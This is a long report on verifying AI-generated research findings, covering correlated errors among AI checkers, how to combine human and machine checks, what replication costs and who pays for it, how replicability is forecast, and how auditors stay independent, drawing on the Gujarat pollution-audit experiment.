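Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors on each list, and *m* is the number on both. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) traces the formula to the mathematician George Pólya, who suggested it for proofreaders in 1975. The formula works only if the two checkers find errors independently.

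If one AI checker finds 20 errors in a paper, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two have found 25 different errors, so about five remain.

Now suppose the paper contains 30 more errors that neither checker can detect, because both were trained on much the same data. The lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 30, but the true total is 60 and 35 errors remain undetected. The formula fails because the checkers are not independent. One found a third of the 60 errors and the other a quarter, so if they were independent, their lists would have about five errors in common, not ten. A large overlap can mean that the checkers have found nearly all the errors or that they miss the same ones, and it is impossible to tell which from the two lists alone.

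A third AI system with the same blind spot would only confirm the estimate of 30. A person could correct it, even one who finds fewer errors than either AI system. If the person catches only 12 of the 60 errors but is equally likely to notice any of them, about five of those 12 will be among the 25 that the AI systems found. Applying the formula to the person's list and the combined AI list gives 25 × 12 / 5 = 60. This estimate would still leave out errors that people and AI systems both tend to miss.

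### How often models make the same mistakes

The measurement closest to a replication team's work comes from cancer research. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared the limitations that language models and human experts named in published papers. The models tended to name similar limitations, while the experts mostly named different, complementary ones.

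Other studies use questions with known answers, which makes errors easier to count. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better. They measured the correlation between the models' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models always err together. They then estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as a panel of *k* judges with average correlation *ρ*:

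effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two sets of instructions each. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Stronger models made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges who are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.6% of questions. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5%.

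Results from other tasks also suggest that models share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

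Some of this agreement may come from faults in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that answers correctly will appear to make the same error. This matters most for strong models. If a model appears to be wrong 8% of the time, a 2% error rate in the answer key could account for a quarter of its apparent errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists faulty questions, shared training data and shared misconceptions as possible reasons why GPT and Claude models confidently gave the same wrong answers.

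AI agents can vary widely in their choice of method. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gave agents a dataset on immigration and support for social policy that 73 human teams had already analysed. Across 20 runs, Codex's choices of method were as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code's were considerably more varied. Repeated runs could therefore be useful for robustness checks, which need a range of defensible analyses, but even varied analyses can all leave out the same confounder.

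None of these studies measured how well an AI system checks another AI system's findings, which is the case that matters most here. An AI author that reviews its own draft will remove the errors it can detect, so those that remain are mostly ones it can't. A similar checker would be worst at finding those same errors, so it could do much worse on such a paper than on papers by people.

### How far the remedies help

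Using models from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, strong models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three models from Google. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) suggests that signs of how a model was made may predict shared errors better than the company's name does.

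Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel more independent, but the weak models also make many more errors. A strong model and a weak one had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok.

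To get around this, a replication team should pool every fault its models suspect and test each one, even if only one model noticed it, instead of taking a vote. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. In a law quiz, nobody can tell which model is right without already knowing the answer. But if one model suspects a coding error, someone can correct the line, rerun the analysis and see what changes.

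Methods without AI don't share the models' systematic errors. *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026), a post on Daniël Lakens's blog The 20% Statistician, introduces a tool that uses ordinary code to look for missing files, faulty file paths and libraries that the analysis needs but doesn't load. The tool can't judge whether an analysis makes sense. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) combines the two approaches by using a language model to direct the work and fixed code to do the calculations, which gives the model fewer chances to make up a number.

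Running code also helps when the checker is an AI system. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed each other's work for twelve weeks. About two-thirds ran on Claude models, so many must have reviewed work by the same or a closely related model. Maier still calls the agents reliable checkers when they ran the code, probably because the code's output does not depend on the reviewer's judgment.

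If nobody can rerun the work, a checker can at least look up the sources. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests a panel of AI judges on deliberately corrupted factual claims to see whether the judges miss the same ones. Where the risk of false agreement is high, it checks the claims the panel accepts against source documents.

Sealed human passes are the most promising remedy for errors of judgment, but also the slowest.

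### Which findings should go on to people

Machines can already reproduce results at a scale people can't match. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow on the data and code from 4,452 economics papers. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. By comparison, the human-led SCORE project's reproductions covered 143 papers. No journal could ask experts to examine 78% of its articles, so a discrepancy alone can't be the reason to send a paper to a human reviewer.

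AI systems have also become good at finding specific faults. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, planted errors in policy research and found that the best models' detection rate rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. The 99% applies only to the kinds of error they thought to plant.

False alarms from AI checkers seem manageable. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to compare 87 machine-learning papers with their code. The system reported 609 discrepancies after trying to refute them in a second pass. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% either incorrect or trivial. This is a much lower rate of false alarms than many bug-bounty programmes have, but it doesn't show how many faults the system missed.

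*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) shows how AI can narrow the work for experts. Its AI system reproduced 77.4% of the individual claims in 20 published studies that used SEER, a US cancer registry. It then tested 579 fully reproduced findings with other defensible analyses and flagged 55 for experts. The experts examined ten of these, dismissed nine and decided one might matter.

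Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, reach a similar conclusion from a survey of the field. AI systems do best on structured tasks with an outside check, and worst on novelty and scientific judgment. These results support the following division of labour for data analyses:

| Check | Who does it | What goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Are the files complete, and does the code run? | Ordinary software, then an AI agent for repairs | Material that neither can get to run |
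| Does the code produce the published numbers? | An AI agent that has not seen the numbers | Differences that could change the conclusion |
| Does the code contain errors? | Several AI agents, with their findings pooled | Every suspected major error |
| Does the result survive other defensible choices? | AI agents, with a log of every analysis | Results that change substantially |
| Is the claim new, and does the analysis answer the question? | People, with AI help after a sealed first pass | Every finding that people will act on |

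People should also examine a random sample of the findings that the machines pass, because shared errors will be among those, and a team that looks only at flagged findings would miss them. In the cancer study, the system left 524 findings unflagged. If experts checked 60 of them at random and found no serious problems, the true rate of serious problems would probably be below 5%, which could still mean up to 26 bad findings.

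## What checking costs, who pays and which findings are chosen

It costs money to have people read even a random sample of the findings that machines have passed. Rerunning a paper's code costs a few hundred dollars and repeating a laboratory study costs around $50,000, so a funder can rerun the code of more than a hundred papers for the price of repeating one laboratory study.

### What a check costs

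| Check | Approximate cost per paper | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing an economics paper | $365 | Average across ten leading journals |
| Data editor's work at the American Economic Association | $750 | The association's costs per article |
| The Replication Engine (proposed) | $670 | $10 million for 15,000 papers |
| Replicating a social science paper | Up to $46,000 | $7.6 million for 164 papers |
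| Replicating a cancer biology paper | $50,000 | Actual spending |

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* cites the first two figures. They are low partly because the original authors have already supplied data and code. A check gets harder the further back it starts. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes 67 teams that tried to reproduce 64 articles from the journal *Psychological Science*. Starting from the authors' final dataset, 58.2% of the articles were fully reproducible. Starting from the raw data, only 28.4% were, because the teams had to reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and whom they had excluded. If an AI system guessed some of the walking times while building its dataset, a $365 check would probably not detect it.

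Brodeur and Barbarioli want journals to use a system of AI agents called the Replication Engine. They ask the US government to fund a pilot with $3 million a year for three years, plus $1 million in cloud computing credits. At about $670 a paper, the pilot would cost more than reproducing the same papers by hand. But the money would also pay for building the software, and the agents would do more than rerun the code. Checking later papers should be much cheaper.

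The last two figures in the table come from Reason's *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything* (2026), an opinion piece by Aaron Brown. The social science figure is an upper limit because it assumes that all of a $7.6 million grant for SCORE went to replications. The cancer biology project started with $1.3 million from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. Brown describes this as a grant for 50 experiments, but 50 is the number Errington and colleagues finished, from 23 of the 53 papers in their plan. The grant works out to about $25,000 for each planned paper, or about $57,000 for each one they finished. A funder should therefore expect to pay for some replications that never produce a result.

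### A budget for a small team

Suppose a team checks 40 findings a year: 30 data analyses, five proofs and five laboratory results. Only the laboratory price below comes from a real project.

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four checkers and a manager | $150,000 each, including benefits | $750,000 |
| Outside specialists | Two days per finding at $1,000 a day | $80,000 |
| Laboratory replications | Five at $50,000, as in the cancer project | $250,000 |
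| AI model fees | $500 per finding | $20,000 |
| Computing | Includes access to a machine for very large Lean proofs | $50,000 |
| Planted-error tests and an outsider to hold sealed lists | Lump sum | $30,000 |
| Office, legal advice and insurance | Lump sum | $120,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,300,000** |

The workload also rests on assumptions. Four checkers working 200 days each have 800 days a year. I allow 20 days for each data analysis or proof: 13 days for the replication, which is what the Institute for Replication's teams spent on a paper, four for a sealed first pass by two people, and three for the authors' reply and the report. Thirty-five of these checks take 700 days, leaving 100 for staff tests, false starts and supervising the outside laboratories. A proof whose definitions run to thousands of lines would take far longer than 20 days.

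Checking a finding costs $32,500 on average, or about $26,000 without the laboratories' fees. Even the lower figure is about 70 times the cost of reproducing an economics paper, because reproduction is only the first part of the team's work.

Salaries make up more than half of the budget, so the average cost per finding depends heavily on the 20 days allowed for each data analysis or proof. If AI agents cut that to ten, the same staff could check 70 of them instead of 35. Extra specialists and model fees would raise the total to about $1.39 million, but the average would fall to $18,500. Faster agents would save little on the five laboratory results, and a randomised trial of early walking would need a separate grant.

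### Why checking is underfunded

*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* gives the standard economic explanation that verification produces a public good at a private cost. Suppose 200 hospitals are considering the walking routine, and each would waste $5,000 on it if the study were wrong. Together they have $1 million at risk, so a $26,000 check is well worth paying for. But no hospital would spend $26,000 to protect $5,000, and each would gladly read a report that another had paid for.

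Brodeur and Barbarioli say that physics journals will not invest in tools for economics, nor economics journals in tools for physics, so even publishers who want to pay would each build a narrow tool.

Researchers gain little from checking either, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (2026).

Checking is also politically difficult. The benefits are spread over many people, most of whom will never hear of the check, while a failed check harms a few researchers who know what they stand to lose. The recent history of the largest government plan suggests how much this matters.

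### Government programmes

The Dutch Research Council was the first national funder to offer grants for replication. In July 2016 it announced a three-year pilot worth €3 million, and Lakens (2016) describes his small part in it in *NWO pilot project will fund €3.000.000 worth of replication research*. Editage's *Dutch organization launches world’s first national fund for replication studies* reports that the pilot was for replicating "cornerstone research", meaning much-cited social science and health studies with far-reaching consequences.

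The grants continue under Open Science NL, a national programme. University of Groningen's *26 funding awarded for open science* (2026) reports that 27 applicants won grants to reanalyse data, repeat experiments or run slightly altered versions of earlier studies. One will revisit how to encourage cashew farmers in Ghana to use fertiliser. Open Science NL's *Work programme 2026-2027* again includes replication studies, so the grants have outlasted the pilot by years. They are still small compared with the programme's other spending. VU Amsterdam's *Open Science NL grants for open science infrastructure and replication studies* (2025) describes a €35 million round for 45 infrastructure projects.

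The main weakness of this model for AI-generated findings is that it depends on researchers applying. A finding gets checked only if someone with the right skills wants to spend a year or more on it, and by then the AI system may have produced hundreds of others.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, came close to setting up permanent teams. In January 2026, NIH staff proposed a five-year, $175 million programme called R3PEATS, with $20 million a year for replication centres. The May version, NIH's *R3PEATS* (2026), cut the total to $161.7 million and set aside $74.4 million for four centres. Each centre would have cost about $4.2 million a year once running, roughly three times the model budget above.

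The plan had to go through the Council of Councils, an advisory body made up largely of researchers whom NIH funds. Members worried that the plan would concentrate replication in a few institutions and make NIH the arbiter of which findings were strong, according to *NIH Council of Councils Holds Spring Meeting* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations. Neely (2026) reports in *NIH Council of Councils Discusses Emerging Priorities* that the council put off a decision, and NIH's *Council of Councils Meeting* (2026) lists another vote for 10 September.

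NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced the final programme that month. It has $174 million over five years but no replication centres. Reason gives the split:

| Part of the programme | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Multi-team triangulation | 45.00 |
| Network and community | 44.75 |
| Grassroots rigor projects | 42.40 |
| Rigor scholar awards | 38.25 |
| NIH staff and workshops | 3.75 |

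Reason concludes that NIH has reserved nothing for replicating published findings. That probably describes the budget lines fairly, though "multi-team triangulation" sounds as if several groups will test the same question in different ways, and some may test published claims. The whole programme amounts to about 0.07% of NIH's budget each year. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in January 2025 that replication should get at least 20%.

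Reason presents the council's objections as grantees protecting themselves. I think that is only half right, because a small committee that decides whose work to test does have a lot of power, and a government agency that labels findings strong or weak could misuse it. But NIH could have dealt with the first problem by choosing studies at random. Removing the centres prevented a biased choice only because no studies would be chosen at all.

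Some people at the NIH still want such teams. One winner of an NIH replication prize, Rodrigo Carrillo-Larco of Emory University, proposed an independent team to test published models that predict patients' risk of disease. The prize was for the idea, however, and does not pay the salaries of a team.

### Foundations

Private foundations can move faster and do not need approval from the people whose work they want to test. The Arnold Foundation's $1.3 million would fund the model team for one year. Open Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded the Institute for Replication's experiment with 103 teams. The Simons Foundation's $15 million mathematics effort is larger, but includes money from OpenAI and Anthropic.

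Foundations tend to fund projects, but a checking team is useful only if it continues from year to year. Foundation money can also give governments a reason to do less. In Undark's *Go Forth and Replicate* (2017), NIH's principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, said the financial need was smaller in the United States because foundations had stepped in. Nine years later, NIH's plan for replication centres failed, and no foundation has set up a standing team for AI-generated findings.

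A foundation is probably still the best funder for the first two or three years. It could pay for a team to build up a record of checks, which a government or an industry could judge before committing to longer funding.

### A levy on the companies

Financial auditing has a more durable arrangement. After the Enron accounting scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit publicly traded companies. Most of its money comes from an annual fee that those companies and brokers must pay by law, with bigger companies paying more. The board's 2025 budget of about $400 million would fund some 300 teams like the one above.

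Audited companies pay most of the fee, and the audit firms that the board inspects pay less. An AI equivalent would charge every company that announces AI-generated findings. Ten companies paying $130,000 each, a trivial amount for a large AI developer, would support one team. Making the charge compulsory would also prevent free-riding, because no company could save money by letting its rivals pay.

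But a levy needs a law, and a legislature can repeal it. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have closed the PCAOB and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, but the Senate dropped that part. Companies that pay a levy will lobby to keep it low, so the rules on who sets the levy matter as much as its size.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests something similar for basic science. Whenever a commercial discovery was licensed, the market would automatically put a tiny percentage of the fee towards the computing and validation costs of basic research. At 0.1%, funding one checking team would require the market to handle $1.3 billion in licensing fees each year.

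### Escrows and bounties

The same paper proposes paying for each check with royalties from the finding itself. When an AI scientist's discovery starts to earn royalties, a smart contract (a program that carries out a payment when set conditions are met) would lock part of the money in escrow. The market would offer an independent laboratory a bounty to repeat the experiment. The AI scientist would get the rest of its money only if the experiment worked again.

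This is still only a proposal. The closest working examples are small programmes such as ERROR, which pays its reviewers from a university fund.

An escrow is attractive because it makes more money available for checking when a finding earns more. But many important findings earn nothing. The walking study would bring in no royalties to fund its own check, and neither would most proofs. An honest discoverer can also lose out by chance. If a replication has 90% power, one true finding in ten will fail and its owner will lose access to the money, at least until someone tries again.

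Collusion is the most serious problem. Suppose $1 million is in escrow and the laboratory's bounty is $50,000. The company behind the AI scientist could offer the laboratory $200,000 to report a false success, and both would profit. *Agentic Economies* proposes to assign laboratories at random, hide the discoverer's identity from them, and require a deposit that they lose if they are caught cheating. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $1 million to outweigh the bribe, which is more than most university laboratories could afford.

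The contract also needs confirmation that the experiment took place, a requirement programmers call the oracle problem. The paper proposes that laboratory instruments sign their measurements with a cryptographic key. A signature can show which machine produced a reading and when, but not whether the machine contained the right powder, so the paper also suggests monitoring where the materials came from. The scheme then needs inspectors, who also have to be paid.

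### Random sampling

Whoever pays, a team that can check 40 findings a year will leave nearly all AI-generated findings unchecked. If it chooses the 40 at random, it can estimate how many of the others are wrong. If ten fail, the best estimate of the failure rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 40%. Hand-picked checks can't provide even this imprecise estimate, however many the team does, because people pick findings they already find interesting or suspicious.

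A lottery can also deter carelessness. Suppose a company saves $20,000 by skipping its own checks on a finding, and public exposure of a serious mistake would cost it $500,000 in lost business. Skipping the checks loses money if the resulting mistakes have more than a 4% chance of exposure. If the team draws one finding in ten and catches half of the serious mistakes, the chance is 5%. The deterrent disappears if nobody publishes the failures or customers don't care about them.

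The drawback of choosing findings purely at random is that the team would spend most of its year checking claims that nobody was going to use, because most findings have few readers.

### When a check is worth its price

The alternative is to choose by stakes and doubt. A check is worth paying for if

chance that it changes a decision × loss avoided > price of the check

Suppose a group of hospitals plans to spend $2 million on extra physiotherapists because of the walking study. Its managers think there is a 40% chance that walking does not shorten hospital stays. If it doesn't, a $26,000 check would have a 70% chance of showing this, and the managers would then cancel the plan. The chance that the check prevents the mistake is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the expected saving is $560,000.

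| Case | Chance the finding is wrong | Loss avoided | Expected saving | Worth $26,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group, real doubt | 40% | $2 million | $560,000 | Yes |
| Hospital group, little doubt | 1% | $2 million | $14,000 | No |
| One ward, real doubt | 40% | $50,000 | $14,000 | No |

A check is worth paying for only when the finding is in doubt and the stakes are high. The expected saving is also zero if the hospital's managers have already signed the contracts or would go ahead whatever the team found. A check that arrives after the decision may still help another hospital facing the same choice.

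The formula leaves out the harm from false alarms. If walking does help and has a net benefit of $1 million, and the check wrongly rejects it 5% of the time, the expected harm is 0.6 × 0.05 × $1 million = $30,000. The check is still well worth doing, but in a closer case this harm could make it not worth doing.

Whether the check is worth buying depends on whose losses are counted. The single ward should not buy it for itself, but if 50 wards are in the same position, the expected saving is $700,000, and a funder acting for all of them should buy it. Because of this same public-good problem, a team should add up the losses of everyone who might use a finding, not only those of the client who asks.

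Cheap checks pass the test much more easily than expensive ones. For the single ward, a $365 reproduction would be worthwhile if it had even a 1% chance of preventing the $50,000 loss. *Agentic Economies* recommends working in stages, with computer checks first, then small studies, and full-scale experiments only for ideas that survive. A team should do the same. If more findings pass the test than it has time to check, it should start with those that offer the largest expected saving per dollar.

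Choosing by stakes and measuring the error rate need not compete. The team can draw every finding by lottery but give the important ones better odds. Suppose there are 20 high-stakes findings, each with a 50% chance of selection, and 600 others with a 5% chance each. The team would check about ten of the first and 30 of the second. If two of the ten and nine of the 30 fail, each failure counts for one divided by its chance of selection:

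2 / 0.5 + 9 / 0.05 = 4 + 180 = 184

About 184 of the 620 findings, or 30%, would probably fail replication. This estimate is less precise than one from a sample of 40 in which every finding was equally likely to be chosen, but the team has checked half of the findings that matter most. Because the selection is random, companies also can't be sure that any finding will escape checking, and committee members can't pick a colleague's paper out of spite.

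### Forecasting which findings will replicate

The rule needs an estimate of doubt, and several groups have tried to produce one without replicating the study. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if a study replicates, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects covering 103 findings, about half of which had replicated. The markets were on the right side of 50% for 73% of the findings. Averaging researchers' survey answers worked nearly as well. But both methods need dozens of informed people to read about each study, which would be hard to arrange for thousands of AI-generated findings.

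Algorithms would be far cheaper. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes a public competition to test how well they predict replication. In the first round, ten teams used automated methods to estimate the probability that each of 132 social science claims would replicate. The organisers already had the outcomes from SCORE but had not published them.

The teams were judged by the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failure. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the study replicates and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, and picking random numbers between 0 and 1 scores about 0.33 on average.

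Every team's algorithm outperformed random numbers, but none outperformed a constant prediction of 0.5. A funder would have done better to assume even odds for every finding than to use the algorithms.

Tyner, in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a post from August 2026, compares all three rounds:

| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between top- and bottom-rated claims |
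|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 percentage points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

The last column compares the 20% of claims that the teams rated most likely to replicate with the 20% they rated least likely. In the second round, 78% of the top group and 33% of the bottom group replicated. By then, the teams had received the first round's outcomes to train on, which may explain much of the improvement. In the third round, the figures were 61% and 29%, and the most confident forecasts were much too optimistic. The third round's claims came from a separate project on health behaviour, and six of the teams were new.

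These results somewhat overstate how well the algorithms predict, because teams could submit several sets of forecasts and the comparison uses whichever set turned out best. A funder choosing findings has to pick one forecast before knowing the outcome.

Even so, forecasts like those in the third round could help a team choose which findings to check. Suppose a finding has $70,000 at stake, and a $26,000 check catches 70% of false claims. If the algorithm puts the finding in the top group, where 39% failed, the expected saving is about $19,000, less than the check costs. In the bottom group, where 71% failed, the expected saving is about $35,000. Forecasts can't replace checks, though, since almost four in ten findings in the top group failed.

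The claims in the competition all came from published research in social science and health. Nobody knows whether the signs of a weak human study, such as a small sample or a p-value just under 0.05, also mark a weak AI-generated finding. An AI system that has run 1,000 analyses can easily report one with a large sample and a tiny p-value. A checking team could test this at almost no extra cost by recording an algorithm's forecast before each check and scoring it against the result.

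## Keeping the checkers independent of the laboratories

Capture is the process by which a checker comes to serve the interests of those it checks. Even without a bribe, a team that depends on a company for money, data or future work may word each report a little more gently than the last, while its members sincerely believe they are being fair.

### Six routes of capture

Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals the AI system that produced the walking study, and a team is about to check the study.

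If the company chooses the team, it can get private opinions from several and publish only the most favourable. Suppose a study has a serious flaw, and five qualified teams each have a 20% chance of missing it. A team picked at random will pass the study 20% of the time. If the company consults all five, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, assuming the teams err independently. This can happen even if every team does honest work. OpenAI itself approached the experts who organised the Yang–Mills group.

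If the company pays the team that checks its findings, the team has an incentive to please the company to win the next contract. A low fee is also a problem, because a team will not do twenty days of work if it is paid for only two.

The company also controls access to the prompts, logs and failed runs, and sometimes to the computer needed for the check. The expert who checked Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had to borrow a machine from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that safety tests on the finished version of an AI model could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in its development. Apollo benefits from this conclusion because it does this kind of testing, but a replication team that sees only the finished paper has the same difficulty.

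A company that can edit the report might remove its most important sentence. Even a company that can only delay publication might do so until the hospitals have signed their contracts.

The company may also be the team members' next employer, and few people want to embarrass a firm they hope to join.

Free AI tools are a less obvious threat to the checkers' independence. A team that builds its work around one company's models can't easily give them up, and the company may be able to see the team's queries. The tools may also make the same errors as the system that produced the finding.

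### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the party being checked no longer chooses or pays its checker. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

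Under the usual system, the factory hired and paid the auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who cheated, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and the average was about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

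The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left 240 in the usual one.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the factory | By random draw |
| Payment | By the factory, about 24,000 rupees | From a central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew about | A random 20% of readings |
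| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | About 6% |

Staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

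Auditors in the usual system often reported readings just below the legal limit. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked in both systems at the same time. The effect held when the researchers compared reports by the same firm across the two systems, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

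A survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mainly because the dirtiest factories had cut their emissions. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although other evidence from the study suggests that pay for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a side payment. If factories chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract customers even with back-checks. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

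### Which features carry over to science

The random draw, the fixed fee and the central pool would all work for data analyses like the walking study, but less well for narrow subjects like jumbo phages. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while a narrow subject might have only four specialists who all know each other, and choosing among them at random would offer little protection. A funder could still draw the statistician and programmer at random, and have the specialist answer written questions without writing the verdict.

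Back-checks are harder to transfer to data analysis. Two competent people who measure the same chimney ten days apart should usually get similar numbers, but competent teams that analyse the same data may disagree for good reasons, as the 29 teams that studied red cards in football did. If a funder paid teams to agree with the back-check, they would learn to predict what a typical team would report, and would have less reason to report the faults that a typical team misses, which are often the most valuable to find.

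Paying teams for accuracy therefore suits only work with a known answer, such as whether the code produces the published number or how many planted errors a team finds. For matters of judgment, the best protection is to publish the evidence so that others can disagree. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes this case for AI safety, where researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Most sciences have better methods, but new findings often come in areas where the methods are least settled.

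The regulator in Gujarat could also close a factory or cut off its electricity. Even so, only about 70% of the factories in the experiment submitted an audit each year, though some of the others had closed or were not eligible. AI companies have no comparable duty to submit their scientific findings to anyone. A replication team also lacks the regulator's power to impose penalties, so accurate reports will improve laboratories' work only if customers, journals or funders act on them.

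### Drug trials, credit ratings and company audits

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined evidence from 75 papers comparing sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%), so if half of the other studies found it worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

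The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard measures of quality, so poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. A sponsor can get a favourable answer from a well-run trial by choosing the question, for example by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. But companies may also pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to believe in, so some of the 27% may not be bias. A replication team should find out who chose the question, because an AI company could also choose one that favours it and then analyse it flawlessly.

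Selective publication can distort the evidence even when the trials are sound. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues checked whether and how journals had reported 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the regulator's figure was 51%. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

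Bond ratings offer a historical comparison because one agency changed who paid it. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's in those years. After Standard & Poor's began charging the companies in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

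Duflo and colleagues cite two later studies of ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found a wider gap between their ratings when the first agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them. A replication body could likewise separate the staff who negotiate with laboratories from those who write the verdicts.

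Auditors of company accounts face rules on rotation and hiring. In the United States, the lead partner on an audit must step aside after five years. A firm can't audit a company whose finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

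Changing firms can make audits worse at first. Italy has required such changes for decades, and Mara Cameran and colleagues found that the quality of audited accounts there was lower in the first three years after a change than later, probably because new auditors take time to learn the business. Rotation was also not enough in Gujarat, where a three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reports because factories still chose their next auditors.

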